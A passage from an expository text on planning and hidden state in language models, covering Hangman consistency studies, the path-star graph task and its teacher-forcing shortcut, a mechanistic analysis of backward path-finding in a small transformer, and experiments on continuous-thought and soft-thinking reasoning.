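In longer games, models contradict themselves because they haven't chosen an answer. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four open models host Hangman. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. They asked for the secret word in one branch, and in each of the others asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. A consistent host should confirm only the word it revealed. The models were consistent in this way in 2 to 12 percent of games, and in 2 to 26 percent when they played a patient with a secret illness. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed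 several different words for the same Hangman game.

Baldelli and colleagues prove that this problem affects any model that sees only the conversation, however skilled it is. If two words fit the conversation so far but call for different replies to the next guess, the model's reply probabilities are the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret, so it can't guarantee the right reply for both. A private record removes this difficulty. When the models could keep their hidden reasoning between turns, they were consistent in 82 to 98 percent of Hangman games.

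Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, found the same failure in a commercial product. In November 2026, they played five games with ChatGPT Voice in which it had to choose a five-digit number and score guesses. In every game, it said it had chosen a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. When the player guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were right.

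Consistent answers would not prove that the host of a number-guessing game had chosen a number in advance. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host with no fixed number. At each turn, it randomly picked a number compatible with its earlier answers and scored the guess against that number, so it never contradicted itself. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, the same as against a host that had fixed its number at the start.

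## Finding paths in graphs: from the goal backward and along many branches

Efficient methods for finding a path through a graph (a set of nodes connected by edges) are well known, and researchers can train a small transformer on this task alone and check which method it learns. Writing a couplet has no single right method, so it is hard to say in advance what to look for inside a model that writes one. Some of the path-finding models work backward from a goal and others follow many branches at once, so they show what both abilities look like when they are present.

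### One choice among four arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the path-star task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The task uses a graph in which several arms of equal length lead away from a central node. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the nodes from the centre to the goal, and the only real decision is which arm to take.

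Suppose that the centre is node 7 and there are four arms:

- 7 → 12 → 31 → 5
- 7 → 44 → 9 → 18
- 7 → 26 → 3 → 40
- 7 → 15 → 22 → 8

If the goal is 18, the correct answer is 7, 44, 9, 18. The model sees only the twelve edges in random order. Four of them start at 7, and nothing in those four edges shows which one leads to 18. A model that considers only the next step therefore has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly.

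A model can avoid guessing by working backward from the goal. The only edge into 18 comes from 9, and the only edge into 9 comes from 44, which is next to the centre. It could also follow all four arms forward until it found 18, but that takes more work. Once the model has written 44, the rest is easy because every later node has at most one outgoing edge.

The first step depends on the last node, much as "an" depends on "accountant". But the prompt gives the last node, as the user gave the "4" in Claude's cosine problem, so the model only has to work out the path to it.

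### How correct answers teach a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three kinds of model on 200,000 of these puzzles: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models learned the training puzzles perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than chance, which is 1/*d* for a graph with *d* arms.

The researchers blame teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving a model the correct text up to each token it has to predict in training. If *p* is the prompt and the correct nodes after the centre are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, training minimises

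$$-\log P(v_1\mid p)-\log P(v_2\mid p,v_1)-\log P(v_3\mid p,v_1,v_2).$$

In the example's second term, the model has to predict 9 when it already has 44. It only has to look up the edge that starts at 44, and the third term takes the same kind of lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

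Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first term can still train it to trace back from the goal. That term gives little guidance, because a trace with one wrong step ends at an arbitrary node. Suppose an arm requires four steps back and the model could learn any of ten operations at each step. Only one of the 10,000 combinations would improve its guess.

Several experiments support this account. Given a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, performed much better. Even those trained from scratch could solve the task, so the models were able to learn each step back.

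The researchers also replaced the correct answer in the input with a repeated placeholder, which makes the shortcut impossible. In most cases, the models then failed to learn even the training puzzles. But they solved some of the easier graphs, and on one of them GPT-2 large learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it were working backward.

### Changing what the model trains on

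Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure with as few as nine nodes but found that it depends on details of the training. Small transformers could learn the task by ordinary next-token prediction after any one of several changes, such as:

- hiding parts of the correct answer during training
- naming a random node on the correct arm as the goal, instead of always the last
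- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees, then testing on stars

The second and third changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that all these changes help because they give the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is 9 instead of 18, the model only has to take one step back to find 44, and once it has learned to take one step, it can learn to take two.

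One experiment suggests that choosing an arm isn't the hard part. Before answering, the models had to write down the first and last node of every arm. They learned which nodes began an arm and which ended one, but they usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. To match them, a model only has to follow each arm, without choosing between arms.

Frydenlund seems right to conclude that the task doesn't show a general flaw in next-token prediction. But none of the remedies worked reliably as the graphs grew, and the largest graph had only five arms of 15 nodes. The result shows that small models can learn the method under favourable conditions, but not that ordinary training on text provides those conditions.

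Multi-token prediction also helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy on two-armed stars from 50 to 100 percent by training the model to predict just one extra token. At test time, the model still wrote one token at a time. The advantage mostly held in trees that branch at every step, where the previous node doesn't determine the next one, so the shortcut is useless.

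Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of multi-token prediction with a two-layer model and a path of three nodes. The second token the model must predict is the goal, which it can copy from the prompt. This teaches the first layer to retrieve the goal, and the second layer can then learn to find the node that points to it. They proved this for a simplified transformer and found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer one. Multi-token prediction also raised accuracy on the logic problem 3-SAT from 10 percent to as much as 87 percent, but on the number game Countdown it raised accuracy only from 60 to 65 percent.

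*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several training objectives with extra predictions made next-token prediction significantly worse in tests on stories.

Masked diffusion language models make the backward order visible because they start with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a model that solved five-armed stars filled in the path from right to left, while one that failed guessed from left to right. A model that must write from left to right can solve the puzzle only if it works backward internally.

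### Climbing a tree, one layer at a time

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a model that does that. They trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. Each node had at most two children, and the goal was always a leaf (a node with no children). The model wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 trees it had not seen. The training trees had paths of different lengths, which may be why ordinary next-token training was enough, according to Frydenlund.

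Take the path R → A → B → C → G, where R is the root and G the goal. The model has to write A next, and this is what attention brings to the last position of the prompt:

| Layer | Node that arrives at the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | G, the goal |
| 2 | C, the parent of G |
| 3 | B, the parent of C |
| 4 | A, the parent of B |
| 5 | R, the root |
| 6 | None, because the climb has reached the root |

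For each edge, the first layer also copies the source node to the position of the target node. For an edge from B to C, the position for "C" then also records that C comes from B. In the following layers, "deduction heads", as Brinkmann and colleagues call them, find the edge that ends at the current node and copy its source. Each of these layers climbs one edge, so a model with *L* layers can climb at most *L* − 1 edges this way, or five here.

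The researchers tested this by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level the head was supposed to have reached. If the output encodes only that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the model performed nearly as well after the swap.

This model literally works backward, computing C before B and B before A, then writes them in the opposite order. The attribution graph for Claude's couplet contained only one such backward link, from "rabbit" to "like". The two models also seem to differ in how they keep the target available. Claude's "rabbit" features stayed at the line break, while this model copies the goal to each new position on the path, where it can work backward from the goal again.

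### Spare positions and longer paths

The model can also find some longer paths because attention heads work at every position at once. While the last position climbs the tree from the goal, other positions climb from other nodes. For this, the model uses positions that it no longer uses for anything else, such as a comma or a node whose information it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions "register tokens".

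If the last position has traced G back to a node X, and a register token has traced X back to a child of the root, the model can combine the two pieces and get past the five-edge limit. A probe recovered such pieces from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93. When the researchers replaced the register tokens' activity with activity from another tree, the predictions barely changed at distances of up to five edges but changed substantially at longer ones.

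The model works on several parts of the tree before it has the information that determines which ones it will need, then joins those that belong to one path. This is closer to the parallel routes Claude uses for addition, and the parts aren't parallel candidates in the sense that "rabbit" and "habit" are.

If neither method reaches far enough, the model uses a heuristic in its last two layers, favouring children of the current node that have children themselves. A leaf can't lead anywhere else, so this improves the model's guess without tracing a path to the goal.

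A model can also avoid the depth limit by writing the steps down, because each written step replaces a layer of internal computation. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that first write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

The evidence for the circuit is unusually strong, but it comes from one very small model. The prompts used one token for a node at the start of an edge and a different token for the same node at the end of an edge, which may have made the look-ups easier. The researchers also analysed only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves upward. They don't know whether large language models use anything similar.

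### Passing on a vector instead of a token

When written reasoning reaches a fork, the model may give two next nodes a probability of 50 percent each. The program then has to pick one and feed only that node's vector back to the model as the next input. If that node is on the wrong branch, the model has to backtrack or give a wrong answer.

A method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", feeds the model's final vector after each reasoning step back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

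Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that such a vector can represent many branches at once. In their task, the prompt lists the edges of a graph and names a root and two other nodes, only one of which can be reached from the root. The model has to say which. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes within *c* steps of the root and $u_v$ is the vector for node *v*, there is a two-layer transformer whose thought after *c* steps is

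$$t_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c}u_v.$$

For example, a graph might have the edges 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 4, 3 → 5 and 6 → 7. The task is to determine whether the root, 1, leads to 5 or 7.

1. At the start, the thought is just $u_1$.
2. After one step, it is $(u_1+u_2+u_3)/\sqrt{3}$.
3. After two steps, it is $(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4+u_5)/\sqrt{5}$.

The first layer records the two ends of each edge in one place. In the second layer, the thought attends to every edge whose starting node it already contains and adds the node at the other end. An MLP then removes noise and makes the weights equal again. Because the node vectors are orthogonal, the final thought has an overlap of $1/\sqrt{5}\approx 0.45$ with $u_5$ and zero with $u_7$, so the answer is 5.

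The model never had to choose between 2 and 3. But the thought $t_2$ contains a set of nodes rather than complete paths, so it doesn't record that 5 came after 3 and 4 came after 2. The set is enough to determine whether a node can be reached, but writing out the route would take further work.

The construction needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. With the best known method for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of nodes. This doesn't prove that written reasoning must be slower, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question open.

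### What the trained models learned

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on puzzles that take three or four steps, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With continuous thoughts, the model was almost always right. A model of the same size that used written reasoning solved about 75 percent of the puzzles, and a 12-layer model that used written reasoning solved 83 percent.

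They then measured how much attention each thought paid to different edges, added up over the second layer's heads. An edge is "reachable" if the search has already reached its starting node, and "on the frontier" if that node is exactly as many steps from the root as the search has gone:

| Type of edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
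| Reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| On the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the frontier and the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At the first step, the correct edge gets only slightly more attention than the average reachable edge, so the model seems to explore broadly. By the fourth step, it gets several times as much attention as the average frontier edge. The trained model therefore increasingly favours the correct branch, whereas the construction keeps all branches equally active. The thought vectors show the same preference. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't remove a branch from a thought to test the effect.

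Surprisingly, the model learned to represent other paths even though its training data showed only one correct path per puzzle. In a follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) trace this to a quantity μ, which measures how strongly a thought adds the nodes next to those it has reached. The model can't search if μ is close to zero, and it commits too early if μ is large. For example, a node with two incoming edges from the explored area gets a score of 2μ and a node with one gets μ. After a softmax, the ratio of their weights is $e^{\mu}$, which is about 2.7 for μ = 1 but 148 for μ = 5. In a simplified model, the researchers prove that μ first grows and then stays bounded when training uses continuous thoughts, so several branches can keep comparable weights.

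### Pretrained models mostly follow one branch

Large language models can receive similar vectors without any new training. In a method called Soft Thinking, the next input is an average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$e(p)=\sum_i p_i e_i.$$

If the model could use such a mixture, it might continue several lines of reasoning at once. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. All three did worse with Soft Thinking than with ordinary sampling, on average over eight benchmarks.

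To find out why, Wu and colleagues looked for places where QwQ-32B's two most likely tokens led to different continuations, and gave the model a mixture of 60 percent of the first token and 40 percent of the second. The logit lens showed signs of both continuations in the first two or three layers, but after that the first increasingly dominated and the second faded. The most likely token therefore largely determines the next step, and that step's most likely token determines the one after it. They call this the "greedy pitfall".

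Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that replacing a mixture with its most likely token barely changed QwQ-32B's internal activity. This is weaker evidence because most of the mixtures put nearly all their weight on one token. The average entropy was 0.18 nats, slightly less than that of two tokens weighted 95 to 5. The mixtures also often combined punctuation marks or similar tokens, which don't represent different lines of reasoning.

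In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the mixtures. One type of test combined three words for things of different colours, such as blood, grass and sky, with weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent, and asked for the colour. A model that preserved the mixture would answer "red" with 50 percent probability, but the average was 99.5 percent.

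Training causes much of this collapse. Backour measured how well the final layer preserved mixtures of two words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the model switches abruptly from one word to the other at equal weights. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13, while untrained networks with the same design averaged 0.61. The smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 0.63 trained and 0.82 untrained, so larger models preserved mixtures less well.

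Even a network that preserved mixtures perfectly would have trouble over several steps, because the softmax exaggerates differences. Let *w* be the weight of branch A and *u* = 2*w* − 1, so that *u* is 0 for an equal mixture and 1 for pure A. If neither branch has an overall advantage, then

$$u_{t+1}=\tanh\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right),$$

where *L* measures how much the two branches disagree about what should come next. Above *L* = 2, small differences grow. With *L* = 4 and a starting weight of 60 percent, the weight of A becomes 69, 82, 93 and then 97 percent. Below 2, all mixtures drift toward 50–50, and the model loses track of which branch was more likely. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, the measured values were mostly above 2.

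These experiments concern mixtures at the input, which ordinary text never contains. They don't rule out that a model represents two later words at once after reading ordinary text, as Claude may have done with "rabbit" and "habit".

### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning a pretrained model to use continuous thoughts does not appear to solve the problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other small models on the puzzles for which Coconut's developers had reported parallel search. GPT-2 solved 99 percent of the puzzles with or without its thoughts, and no model lost more than one percentage point without them. Reading the thoughts as tokens gave the final answer from the first step onward. The fine-tuned models apparently found the answer while processing the question and then carried it through the thoughts.

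Larger models also seem to make little use of such thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped the reasoning between multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 63 to 43 percent with written reasoning but stayed at 61 percent with Coconut's vectors. However, these were general-knowledge questions, which a model can often answer without several steps of reasoning, so the model had little need for the vectors.

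Training from scratch produced a different result. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' two-layer model, the thoughts gave the most probability to the correct next node but also gave a significant share to wrong neighbours. Removing the thoughts cut the model's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. That is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two options, so the removal probably also disrupted the model in other ways.

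Vector width mattered more than the number of layers. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions solved 96 percent of the puzzles, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions solved 72 percent and hardly used its thoughts. This fits Zhu and colleagues' construction, which gives every token its own direction and therefore needs wider vectors for a larger vocabulary.

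It is less clear why pretraining interferes. In Pythia-1B, the tendency to turn an even mixture into a confident prediction increased gradually over pretraining. But small models that first learned to solve the puzzles with written reasoning could still learn to represent several branches, so next-token training alone doesn't prevent it.

The models that succeeded had a vocabulary of only about 40 tokens and were trained on a single kind of puzzle, with a method designed around continuous thoughts. Their success shows that a transformer can learn to carry several branches forward. It is not evidence that a model trained on ordinary text does the same, because that model has other things to learn and has to turn each step into a token. Small models trained on path puzzles also carried information about a correct path they didn't write, but they too had trained for the task, so this finding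 is not evidence about models trained on ordinary text either.
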